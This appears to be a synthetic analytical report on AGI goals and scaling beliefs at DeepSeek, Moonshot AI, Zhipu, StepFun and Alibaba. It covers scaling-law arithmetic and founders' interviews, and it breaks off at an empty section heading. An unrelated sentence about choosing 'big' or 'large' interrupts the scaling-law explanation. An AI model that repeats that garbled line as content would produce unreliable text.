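# AGI goals and belief in scaling at Chinese AI laboratories

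## The five firms, the meaning of scaling, and how a stated belief can be tested

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, StepFun and Alibaba are Chinese companies that build large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All five have named artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something beyond it, as their goal. AGI here means an AI system with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, though each firm sets its own threshold. Alibaba favours the term artificial superintelligence (ASI), which means a system that surpasses humans and, in Alibaba's usage, improves itself.

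Firms that say they are pursuing AGI usually also say they expect to reach it with larger models, more training data and more computing power. The five firms' announcements on both points are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether the firms mean them, because all five have something to sell and an ambitious story helps to sell it.

### The firms

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had started with two university classmates. He owns 67.4% of the Hangzhou company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), and its latest funding round implies a value of US$86 billion. DeepSeek is best known for its V series of general models and for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It may list on a stock exchange in 2027.

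Yang Zhilin, formerly of Tsinghua University, Google and Meta, founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in early 2023. The company makes the Kimi models. Its backers include Tencent and Alibaba, so one of the five firms partly owns another. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports that the company closed its last private round at a valuation of about US$50 billion, after the success of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and plans to list in the first quarter of 2027.

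Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, develops the GLM family of models. Researchers from Tsinghua, including the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, founded it in Beijing in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that its shares rose by 2,000% in less than six months and then fell more than 85% from their June peak. The company was worth around HK$185 billion on 1 December, according to figures in *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site.

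Jiang Daxin, a former global vice-president of Microsoft, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023 and runs it. Its chairman since January 2026 is Yin Qi, co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, and its investors include Tencent and a Shanghai state investment company, according to *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. StepFun says its Step models run on about 42 million phones and cars, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). In June the press expected StepFun to file for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of up to US$12 billion. Late in the year it was still considering a share sale of about US$500 million.

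Alibaba is the only one of the five firms that entered the last months of 2026 with an established business to help pay for its models. Jack Ma and a group of partners founded it in Hangzhou in 1999 as a trading website, and it is now a listed conglomerate with a large online-retail business and a cloud-computing arm. Its model family is Qwen, and the Qwen app was among the three most used AI apps in China in March 2026, according to QuestMobile data quoted by DoNews. Its chief executive laid out a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025.

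### The scaling law

A language model learns in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model tries actions, a program or a person scores the results (for example, by checking whether code passes its tests), and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text.

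Scaling in its original sense concerned pre-training only. A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and computing power grow, and the best-known one has this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, averaged over a test text. Lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is not fully predictable. A writer might choose either "big" or "large", for example. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A, B, a and b come only from experiment: researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts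 of text and fit the curve to the results.

The gains shrink because N and D are in the denominators. Each doubling of N cuts the size term by the same fraction, but the term is smaller each time, so the loss falls by less. (One more parameter lowers the loss by about aA/N^(a+1), which falls as N grows.) *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the best public estimate of the constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With those values, doubling N cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling D cuts the data term by 22%. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling both takes four times as much compute. The following calculation starts from a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

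| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Predicted loss | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.974 | |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4× | 1.940 | 0.034 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 16× | 1.913 | 0.027 |
| 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 64× | 1.892 | 0.021 |

Growing only the model or only the data helps even less. The loss of an infinitely large model trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens would also stop falling at about 1.892, because the data term would not change. All of these figures are extrapolations from runs of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so they show the shape of the curve better than they forecast any real model.

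The idea behind the formula dates from 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference. These results won converts in a field that had looked for clever designs, because they showed that size mattered much more than design. But doubling the parameters cut the loss by only 5%, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve would have to flatten at some point.

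They also gave advice, which did not last, on how to spend a computing budget. Larger models learned more from each token, so most new computing power should go into model size. With ten times the power, developers should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 to this recommendation. Within two years developers had built models with as many as 530 billion parameters, but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

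Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that as computing power increases, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters against the 280 billion of DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and used the same computing power. Their *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022) reports that it beat Gopher on nearly every task they measured. It also reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks because it had used about five times the computing power, even though it was trained on far too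 little text by the new rule.

The 2022 paper also contained an error. It estimated the best split by three methods, and the error was in the one that used the formula above. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss off the colour of its dot, and found that the printed constants did not fit them. The constants had been rounded too coarsely. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones give about 20, which strengthens the main finding because it agrees with the other two methods and with how DeepMind actually trained Chinchilla.

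Later work has qualified the rule but not overturned it. DeepSeek researchers Bi and colleagues (2024) found that the best ratio depends on the quality of the data, and that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalysed the Chinchilla data and found that two general-purpose statistical methods fit it better than the formula does, though they led to much the same split between size and data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that if every test run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, N and D rise together and no fit can separate their effects, so predictions for other ratios are unreliable. The rule of 20 also covers only the cost of training, so a firm that expects millions of users has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs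 less.

Since 2024, "scaling" has also come to cover things that are not in the formula. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, got better at mathematics and programming with more reinforcement learning. It also improved when it had more computing power while answering, which it used to write out a long chain of reasoning before its reply. DeepSeek followed with R1. A model can improve in this way without any change in N or D. One kind of scaling can therefore slow down while another stays strong, so when someone at one of these firms says that scaling is doing either, it matters which kind they mean.

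### Three claims about scaling

"Believing in scaling" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them, often within one interview.

The most modest claim is the empirical one that scaling still brings gains. The scaling laws support it within the range that researchers have measured, with the shrinking returns described above, but they predict loss and have no term for ability. A 2% fall in loss might come with a new skill or with no change a user would notice, and only tests of the finished model can show which. Scaling optimism, the belief that more parameters, data and computing power will keep producing *large* gains in ability, already goes beyond what the scaling laws support.

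A different claim is that scaling is necessary for AGI, meaning that nobody will get there with small models and modest computing power. This may well be right, but the scaling laws don't establish it. They describe one family of methods, and a better method could reach the same loss with a fraction of the parameters or the text. Someone who believes scaling is necessary will buy as many chips as possible and, without contradiction, also fund research into new methods.

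The sufficiency claim is that scaling will lead to AGI with no new method. It depends on two premises that loss curves can't establish. The first is that a low enough loss brings human-level ability. The second is that the required model and data are within reach, even though each further step requires a multiple of the resources used for the last and the stock of good text is finite. The first premise could fail on continual learning, which is a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training without being retrained from scratch. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, however low its loss. If AGI requires learning on the job as a new employee does, more pre-training of the same kind may never provide that ability.

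The sufficiency claim is hard to test when scaling has its wider meaning. Large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, for example, was a new method by the standards of 2020, but it could also be called more scaling. If every new method counts as scaling once somebody has made it bigger, the claim can't be wrong and has little value. It seems fairer to attribute the claim only to speakers who say, or clearly imply, that nothing essential is missing.

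Spending on chips is consistent with all three claims, so it can't show which of them a firm believes. Spending on alternatives to scaling is more informative. TechNode reported that on the day Zhipu listed, Tang Jie announced a unit called X-Lab to look for new model architectures and "new cognitive paradigms" as part of the company's long-term AGI plans. A firm that thought it needed only more scale would have little reason to set up such a unit.

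### How to test a stated belief

Talk of AGI could be a fundraising pitch. In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors, Liang repeatedly told them that he remained committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). By itself, this is almost worthless as evidence, because a founder who didn't believe in AGI would have told investors the same thing. Situations in which a sincere founder and an insincere one would act differently are more useful, and some record exists of four of them.

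If talk of AGI were only a pitch to investors, a firm that needs no outside money should do little of it. DeepSeek is the best case for testing this. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, Liang said the company's goal was AGI. High-Flyer was then providing all its funding, and he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. But the company did raise money less than two years later, and because a reputation takes years to build, the talk could still have been meant for future investors. This part of the test reveals little about Alibaba, which rents out computing power. Predicting that everyone will need vast amounts of it is a pitch to Alibaba's customers, whether or not the company is also seeking investors.

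If a company talks about AGI only as a pitch, it should also do so less in documents that carry legal liability, such as the prospectus it files before listing. Lawyers cut bold statements whether or not the founder believes them, so a prospectus that omits AGI would prove little. Talk of AGI is harder to dismiss as a pitch when the prospectus names AGI as a purpose for which the company will spend shareholders' money.

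Someone who publicly states a belief they don't hold should say something different in private. It is hard to find a setting private enough to test this. A closed meeting with investors excludes the public, but the speaker still has a reason to appeal to the investors, so the most telling remarks there are the ones that make the investment look less attractive.

Finally, a firm that states a belief only as a pitch should give up nothing for it. Stronger evidence of belief comes from sacrifices that would make no sense for an ordinary software company, such as turning down revenue, raising less money to keep control, or assigning scarce chips and good researchers to work with no product in sight. Buying more chips is not enough, since any firm with paying customers for its models would do that.

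The test has to be applied twice to each firm, once to its goal of AGI and once to its belief in scaling, because a founder can sincerely want AGI and doubt that scaling will reach it. The test can't detect when a founder first made a claim as a pitch and later came to believe it. For most purposes that hardly matters, since by then the belief guides what he does.

A firm that doesn't hold the belief could still pass parts of this test for two other reasons. One is recruitment. Good AI researchers are scarce and many of them want to work on AGI, so a firm has a reason to talk about it and spend on it even when it has all the money it wants. In the same 2024 interview, Liang described publishing papers and releasing models openly as a way to earn respect and attract people. If the talk is aimed at recruits, it should be most prominent in technical reports, university talks and interviews with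 the technology press, and much less so in stock-exchange filings and closed investor meetings. A firm that attracts researchers by talking about AGI and then assigns them to customer projects was using the talk to recruit. This explanation is hard to separate completely from sincere belief, though, because researchers can judge a research programme from the inside and leave if they find the belief isn't real.

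The other explanation is that the talk is meant to please the state. The firms have good reason to care what Beijing thinks. The government is pressing companies to give up their offshore holding structures before they list, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*; StepFun has already done so and Moonshot is doing so now. The Straits Times, citing The Information, reports that regulators have opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the talk is meant for officials, it should follow the vocabulary of official plans and change when the plans change. It should emphasize national self-reliance and industrial uses, and it should be stronger in Chinese and at state occasions than in English-language papers for foreign researchers. What a founder said about AGI in 2023 or 2024, before he needed a regulator's consent to sell shares, is better evidence of his own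 view than the same words in the months before a listing.

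## Interviews with the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek seldom gives interviews, but he gave two long ones to the Chinese business outlet Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024. High-Flyer was paying for DeepSeek's work at the time, so the interviews come fairly close to showing how a founder talks about AGI when he doesn't need to please investors. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI gives interviews more often, and some of his interviewers have been investors themselves.

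### Why a hedge fund chose AGI

Waves published the first interview on 23 May 2023, the month High-Flyer named DeepSeek. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) presented it in *The Madness of High-Flyer* as Liang's first public interview in more than a decade of business. She asked why a hedge fund would want to build large models. Liang answered that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next, so they were asking how to do it rather than why. Many of High-Flyer's early staff had worked on AI, and they had tried several other fields before succeeding in finance.

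Liang acknowledged that he had no business case. He said that basic research earns a poor return and that OpenAI's first backers hadn't been thinking about returns either. DeepSeek would train its own general models, publish most of the results, leave applications to others and test some conjectures. His main conjecture was that human thinking might be a language process, in which a person who believes he is thinking is really weaving words in his head. If so, human-like AGI might come out of language models. Liang called such models "probably a necessary step" towards AGI and planned to add vision later.

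Liang offered the idea that thought is language as a guess. When Yu asked what excited him most about the project, Liang said it was finding out whether the guess was true. If it is, a model that predicts language well enough lacks nothing essential, and half of the sufficiency claim follows.

His belief in computing power was older and firmer. He told Yu that AI techniques kept changing but the ingredients were always models, data and computing power, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that the field would need a great deal of computing power. High-Flyer owned about 100 graphics chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2021 it invested in Firefly II, a 1-billion-yuan cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Two years later, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors, according to a Chinese business magazine that Yu cites.

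High-Flyer's chip purchase is better evidence than anything Liang said, because the firm made it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when DeepSeek didn't exist and talk of AGI would have impressed few people in China. A trading firm does have its own uses for fast chips. Liang replied that a few cards would have been enough for trading alone, but this is hard to check from outside and may understate how many a fund that forecasts prices with machine learning can use. The purchase does meet Liang's own standard for telling believers in AI from speculators. He said that believers are there before and after the excitement, and that they buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts, while speculators rent for a short time.

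In 2023 Liang was also talking to funders outside High-Flyer. He had found that venture capitalists wanted products soon and a way to cash out, and he told Yu that a plan that put research first would have trouble attracting them. He kept the plan. A founder who talked about AGI only to win over investors would have talked about something else once he saw their reaction, so the failed approach makes the 2023 interview more convincing than it would be if he had never looked for money. But he didn't depend on investors' money, because High-Flyer had an adequate research budget and Liang said he could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

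### Architecture, three bets and a wide range of dates

The second interview appeared on 17 July 2024, two months after the release of DeepSeek-V2 set off a price war among Chinese developers. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Most Chinese companies built on the architecture of Llama, Meta's openly released model, and Yu asked why DeepSeek had designed its own. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang granted that Llama was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted to release applications quickly, but said DeepSeek was aiming at AGI with limited resources and so needed model structures that got more ability out of them. He described this as part of the basic research required to scale up to larger models.

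He also estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones to reach the same result because their structure and training methods were worse, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. Together that makes a factor of four, or one full step in the earlier table of predicted losses. So a Chinese laboratory with as many chips as an American one would still have been a full step behind, and American export controls made it hard to get that many.

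V2 used two designs that make scaling more efficient but do not replace it. The first, multi-head latent attention, is a new form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens before it. It cut the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design takes. A young researcher thought of it after reviewing how attention designs had changed over time, and a team then spent months getting it to work. The second was a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are used for any one token, so a model can be very large without doing much more arithmetic.

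Liang said Chinese companies had got used to Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, falling from the sky every 18 months, and were treating the scaling law the same way. In fact, he said, generations of researchers in the West had worked to produce it. If he is right, the gains will continue only while people keep finding ways to extend them, and money alone won't be enough. When Yu suggested that AGI might call for higher-profile fundraising, he replied that more investment doesn't necessarily bring more innovation, or the big companies would already have all of it. Yet he was optimistic when she asked whether the delay of GPT-5 meant that scaling was running out, and he thought the industry was roughly on course.

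Then came the question of when. AGI might take two, five or ten years, Liang said, but it would come within our lifetime. DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap, even internally. It had placed three bets:

- **Mathematics and code.** These are closed systems in which a computer can check the answer, as in the board game Go, so a model might reach a high level of intelligence by teaching itself.
- **Multimodality.** A model may also have to learn from the real world that people live in, for which text is not enough.
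- **Natural language itself.** This was the conjecture of 2023, now one bet among several.

Of DeepSeek's bets, the one on mathematics and code succeeded first. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Liang's forecast of "two, five or ten years" is close to useless, since anything from 2026 to 2034 would fit it. But it is slight evidence that he was sincere, because a pitch gains from a near date and a definite plan, and he offered neither. It is also hard to attribute to him the view that a larger text model is all AGI requires, since he would then have had little reason to make several bets or to add that DeepSeek remained open to all possibilities.

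### Whether Liang was recruiting

By July 2024 Liang had no plans to raise money and named the ban on advanced chips as his real difficulty, so the interview makes more sense as a pitch to recruits than to investors. Liang more or less said so when Yu asked how a company that avoided publicity could be the first choice of good researchers. He replied that the hardest problems in the world attract the best people, and that DeepSeek was working on them. A long stretch of the 2023 interview is also about hiring, and Liang said there that he still needed more people.

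Recruitment can't explain everything, however. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 chips in 2021 but began hiring for large models only at the end of 2022. Yu also reported that DeepSeek was the only one of the seven leading Chinese start-ups in the field that had given up building applications alongside its models, so it had no other work for researchers it had lured with talk of AGI. Liang added that any of his researchers could use chips from the training cluster without approval or an upper limit. We have only his word for this, but new recruits would find out within weeks whether it was true, so he would have had little to gain by inventing it in an interview aimed at them.

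Liang Wenfeng avoids the press, and he probably gave Waves two interviews because he wanted to recruit. That may also explain some of the idealism in his answers, but it doesn't explain what his firm had already bought.

Yu also raised the suspicion that a fund which talks about AI is really advertising itself. Liang answered that High-Flyer no longer raised much money from the public. That doesn't fully settle the question, since a reputation for brilliance helps a fund in other ways. Still, 1 billion yuan would have been a lot to spend on an advertisement that, by Liang's account, most people in 2021 couldn't understand.

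### Yang Zhilin's theory of February 2024

Yang's fullest statement from Moonshot's early days appeared on 21 February 2024 in Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication on technology companies, and ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates it. One of the three interviewers, Li Guangmi, founded a venture-capital firm. That month Moonshot was completing a funding round, led by Alibaba, that raised more than US$1 billion and valued the company at about US$2.5 billion. Yang therefore had a strong incentive to make AGI sound both enormous and within reach, so his confidence is weak evidence. His reasoning is more useful because it was specific enough to compare with what Moonshot did afterwards.

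Yang divided the technology of AGI into three layers. The bottom layer is the scaling law combined with next-token prediction. He said that everyone has this layer, and that OpenAI was ahead in it only because it had invested in the right things for four or five years.

The middle layer has two unsolved problems. The first is how to represent the whole world in one form, as a computer does with 0 and 1. A language model can take in a book or even a video, but not yet a three-dimensional scene or everything on a hard drive. The second is a shortage of data. Yang compared AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable. The data is running out, so the next generation of models has to turn electricity alone into intelligence by learning from data it generates itself.

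The top layer consists of the abilities that users notice: long context, planning over several steps, following instructions, working as an agent, and producing images or sound as well as text. Yang expected companies to differ most in these abilities, which would depend on how well each company had solved the two underlying problems, and he saw this as Moonshot's opportunity.

Yang ended an answer about interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside a model, by remarking that AI is at its core just a set of scaling laws. He argued that nobody would need interpretability if models hardly ever hallucinated, that is, stated falsehoods. He thought more scale would cure hallucination, though not necessarily in pre-training. Alignment, the later training that makes a model behave as people want, had its own scaling law, and he thought the right data would solve the problem. He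 also saw methods as ways to improve the gains from scaling. A mixture of experts lets a developer add parameters without adding computation, and synthetic data, which a model generates, similarly increases the amount of text. In his view, the developer who improved those gains the most would have the advantage.

He thought that scaling would work only if the architecture was general as well as scalable. He said that BERT, the most popular language model of 2019, could never have written an article at any size, and that diffusion, the method behind most image generators, could never become AGI. He saw no major problem with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but he was troubled by the tokenizer, which cuts the input into tokens.

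#### A billion tokens of context

Yang's most distinctive argument concerned context, the text a model can take into account at one time. He retold the history of the field as a history of longer contexts:

| System | Effective context, in Yang's account |
|---|---|
| word2vec, about 2013 | about 5 words |
| Recurrent networks | about 20 |
| LSTMs, an improved recurrent network | several dozen |
| Transformers | several thousand |
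| The best models of early 2024 | hundreds of thousands |

From this he concluded that every problem is ultimately a problem of context, and that a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems. He expected context length to grow exponentially, as in Moore's law. He also stressed that a model must use a long text accurately, which is what he meant by "lossless".

One consequence was that fine-tuning, the retraining of a finished model for a particular purpose, might disappear. A model with a long enough memory could adapt to a user by drawing on their whole history together. This amounts to a proposal for continual learning without changing the model's parameters, because everything it has to learn during use stays in its input as text.

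The table isn't enough to support the conclusion, because models, data and computing power grew along with context from one generation to the next. Transformers also succeeded because they train efficiently on many chips at once. Any of these factors could have caused the progress. The engineering would also be very difficult. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so going from 200,000 tokens to a billion multiplies the length by 5,000 and the number of comparisons by 25 million. Having a record of experience in context may also not be the same as having learned from it.

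#### The scaling of user data

Yang also expected user data to eventually improve language models more than larger base models would, though he said larger base models still brought far greater gains. He cited the image generator Midjourney, whose users' choices had improved it beyond what a larger model alone could achieve. He considered human preferences scarce and indispensable, so he thought a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI.

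This belief was convenient for Moonshot because it implied that its popular chatbot was also useful for research. The company's later choices don't suggest that it relied heavily on this belief. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, a profile from August 2025, reports that Yang cut back some of his consumer ambitions late in 2024 and moved resources back to developing models.

#### The story and the investors

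The interviewers asked whether a model company should tell a story about AGI or one about a "super app". Yang replied that this depends on investors' mindsets, but he considered the relationship between the two goals more important. He said both were goals in themselves for Moonshot, and neither was a means to the other.

He was answering a question about storytelling and immediately went on to separate the story from the goals, so the remark probably isn't a confession. He did admit that a founder fits the story to the audience, which is a reason to discount some of what he told this audience during a funding round.

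He made stronger claims in an interview that Tencent News published on 29 February. Asked how likely the scaling law was to fail eventually, he put the probability at about zero. He agreed that nobody should use a new algorithm for a problem that scaling can solve, and said new algorithms are valuable mainly because they make scaling work better. He also expected some degree of AGI within three years.

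Together, these statements are the closest either founder comes to the sufficiency claim. But Yang counted better alignment data, synthetic data, longer context and user feedback as forms of scaling, and two of his layers still lacked a solution. A probability of zero is easy to defend if whatever solves them will also count as scaling. He also held a narrower belief in larger pre-training runs, and made a forecast about them that can be checked.

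### The forecast of 10^26 operations

Yang said in the Overseas Unicorn interview that computing power was a necessary condition for AGI. The best models of early 2024 had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, and he was quite confident that Moonshot could reach 10^26 within a year.

A simple formula gives the approximate computing cost of pre-training:

C = 6 × N × D

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. In a mixture of experts, N includes only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token.

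Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, 17 months after the interview. Charles (2025), in *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2*, a Chinese summary of the model's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The sum is then

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

or about 3% of what Yang had forecast. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs and the extra cost of attention over long texts. But these would have to come to more than 30 times the pre-training run to close the gap.

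Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026. According to *Kimi K2.5* (Willison, 2026), the company built it by training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. If the number of active parameters stayed the same, the total rises to about 5.9 × 10^24, still only 6% of the target almost two years after the forecast.

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts its size at 2.8 trillion total parameters, but the formula for training compute uses active parameters and training tokens. We can still use it to estimate what a run of 10^26 operations would have required. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters as K2, about 3%, then some 86 billion are active for each token, and the run would have needed about 190 trillion tokens.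 With a more typical 30 trillion tokens, K3 would have had to activate about 556 billion parameters, a fifth of the total. Neither looks likely. K3 may have come much closer to the 10^26 target than K2 did, but it probably didn't reach it in pre-training.

The forecast was plausible when Yang made it. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. At US$2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly US$140 million, which a company with a billion dollars coming in could have paid. Getting the chips was harder for a Chinese company, but Yang told Tencent News that he didn't expect chips to be a major bottleneck for the next year or two.

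Yang may also have found that he didn't need so much compute. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token, which is one of the methods Yang had listed as ways to bend the curve. If it had used all of them, the same training would have taken 9.7 × 10^25 operations, almost exactly the figure he named. Moonshot used about one thirty-second of that.

Yang may have believed his forecast, but the fact that he missed it shows that a founder's predictions about future computing power, made while he is raising money to pay for it, are a poor guide to what his company will train.

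### What Yang came to think should be scaled

Nine months after the forecast, Yang gave a different account of what was limiting AI. On 16 November 2024 Moonshot presented K0-math, a model for mathematical reasoning that followed OpenAI's o1 by two months. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* prints excerpts from his exchange with reporters. He said AI development swings between two states. Sometimes the algorithms and data are ready but computing power is short, as it was from the first transformers to GPT-4. Now, he said, scaling had levelled off, and more computing power might no longer solve the problem directly because good data had become scarce. The limit was the some tens of trillions of tokens (the English text has "terabytes") that people had put on the internet over 20 years.

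Yang's solution was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data by attempting problems. The difficulty then becomes judging whether each line of thought is right. A person might label 100 examples and leave the rest to the model. Yang thought pre-training had half a generation to a full generation of progress left, which he expected the leading models to use up in 2025. After that, he expected developers to continue scaling by other means.

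This was only a partial reversal. In February he had already predicted a shortage of text within the year, and had expected that by 2025 or 2026 models would use most of their computation on data they had generated themselves. But he had also put computing power first on his list of requirements. In November he told the reporters that it would not be the bottleneck for a long time, and that ingenuity would therefore matter more. This suited Moonshot, he added. He said pre-training budgets that rose from US$1 billion one year to US$10 billion the next and US$100 billion after that might not be sustainable, while reinforcement learning started from a much lower base.

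Both times, Yang's theory of progress matched his company's circumstances. He treated computing power as the necessary condition when more than a billion dollars was on the way, and gave it less weight when American rivals could outspend him many times over. But the evidence had also changed. o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could deliver, and others in the field had begun to ask whether pre-training had hit a limit. His new position also gave investors less reason to write very large cheques, which would be surprising if it were only a pitch.

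In a later interview, Yang called the shortage of data an objective fact. The interview seems to date from the second half of 2025, because K2 is the newest model in it. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* summarizes the 90-minute conversation, but its quotations read like machine translation (Anthropic's model Claude appears as "Cloud"), so they are more reliable for Yang's meaning than for his wording. His remedy was to improve token efficiency, or how much a model learns from each token. Moonshot had trained K2 with a version of Muon instead of Adam, the standard optimizer. An optimizer is the procedure that sets how far to adjust each parameter after a batch of predictions. Adam treats each parameter separately, while Muon accounts for how they depend on one another. Yang claimed that a model learns as much from one piece of data with Muon as from two with Adam, so 30 trillion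 good tokens would teach it as much as 60 trillion.

If the claim holds, it is useful when no more good text can be found, but returns still diminish. With the Chinchilla constants, going from 30 to 60 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.005. That extrapolates far beyond the runs behind the formula, but it suggests why Yang put more hope in reinforcement learning, which he said in the same interview currently gave a better return on computing power. He distinguished two ways to use it. A model can think for longer in isolation, like a brain in a fish tank, or it can act, see what happens and act again, which is the approach Moonshot bet on with K2.

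In 2024 he twice said that he saw no fundamental problem with the architecture of language models, but in March 2026 he told China Daily that Moonshot was looking for ways to overhaul it (*Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*). At an Nvidia conference that month, he said that scaling was no longer just a matter of piling up resources (GMT8 Press, 2026). He had also spoken in January 2026 at a gathering of researchers in Beijing, which ChinaTalk covers in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

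### An AGI with no finish line

Yang has been more consistent about pursuing AGI than about how to reach it. In a podcast from around 2024, which AI Proem quotes, he described his team as people who believe AGI is the only thing worth doing in the next decade. The host was a partner at an investment firm, and the remark would have appealed to potential staff as well as investors.

His idea of reaching AGI has become vaguer. In February 2024 he expected some degree of AGI within three years. That November he told reporters that the field was still at an early stage relative to AGI. In the interview about K2 he said that AGI may be a direction rather than something that arrives overnight. He compared the work to climbing a snow-covered mountain that may have no summit, and said he hoped it had none.

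He argued that models already beat 99% of people in mathematics and programming contests, and that these victories had come one at a time. He also pointed out that the steam engine took about a century to reorganize the economy after the mechanical breakthrough. Both examples support the idea that the effects of AI will be gradual, but they are weaker evidence that no threshold exists. AGI usually means broad ability, and a model can win contests for years without being able to do most of what an office worker does.

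Treating AGI as a direction is also convenient for a founder, because he can't miss a goal that has no endpoint. Investors who put in money in 2024 on the expectation of "some degree of AGI" by early 2027 can check in a few months whether it has arrived. On the other hand, the prospect of a near and definite AGI is easier to sell, and Yang had stopped offering it well before Moonshot began preparing to list.

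## Alibaba's 2025 roadmap to superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), also heads its cloud division. On 24 September 2025 he opened the division's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou with a keynote on the path to artificial superintelligence. He presented AGI as a definite stage on that path, whereas Yang Zhilin came to describe it, at around the same time, as a climb that may have no summit. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the fullest English transcript of the keynote.

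### AGI as a starting point

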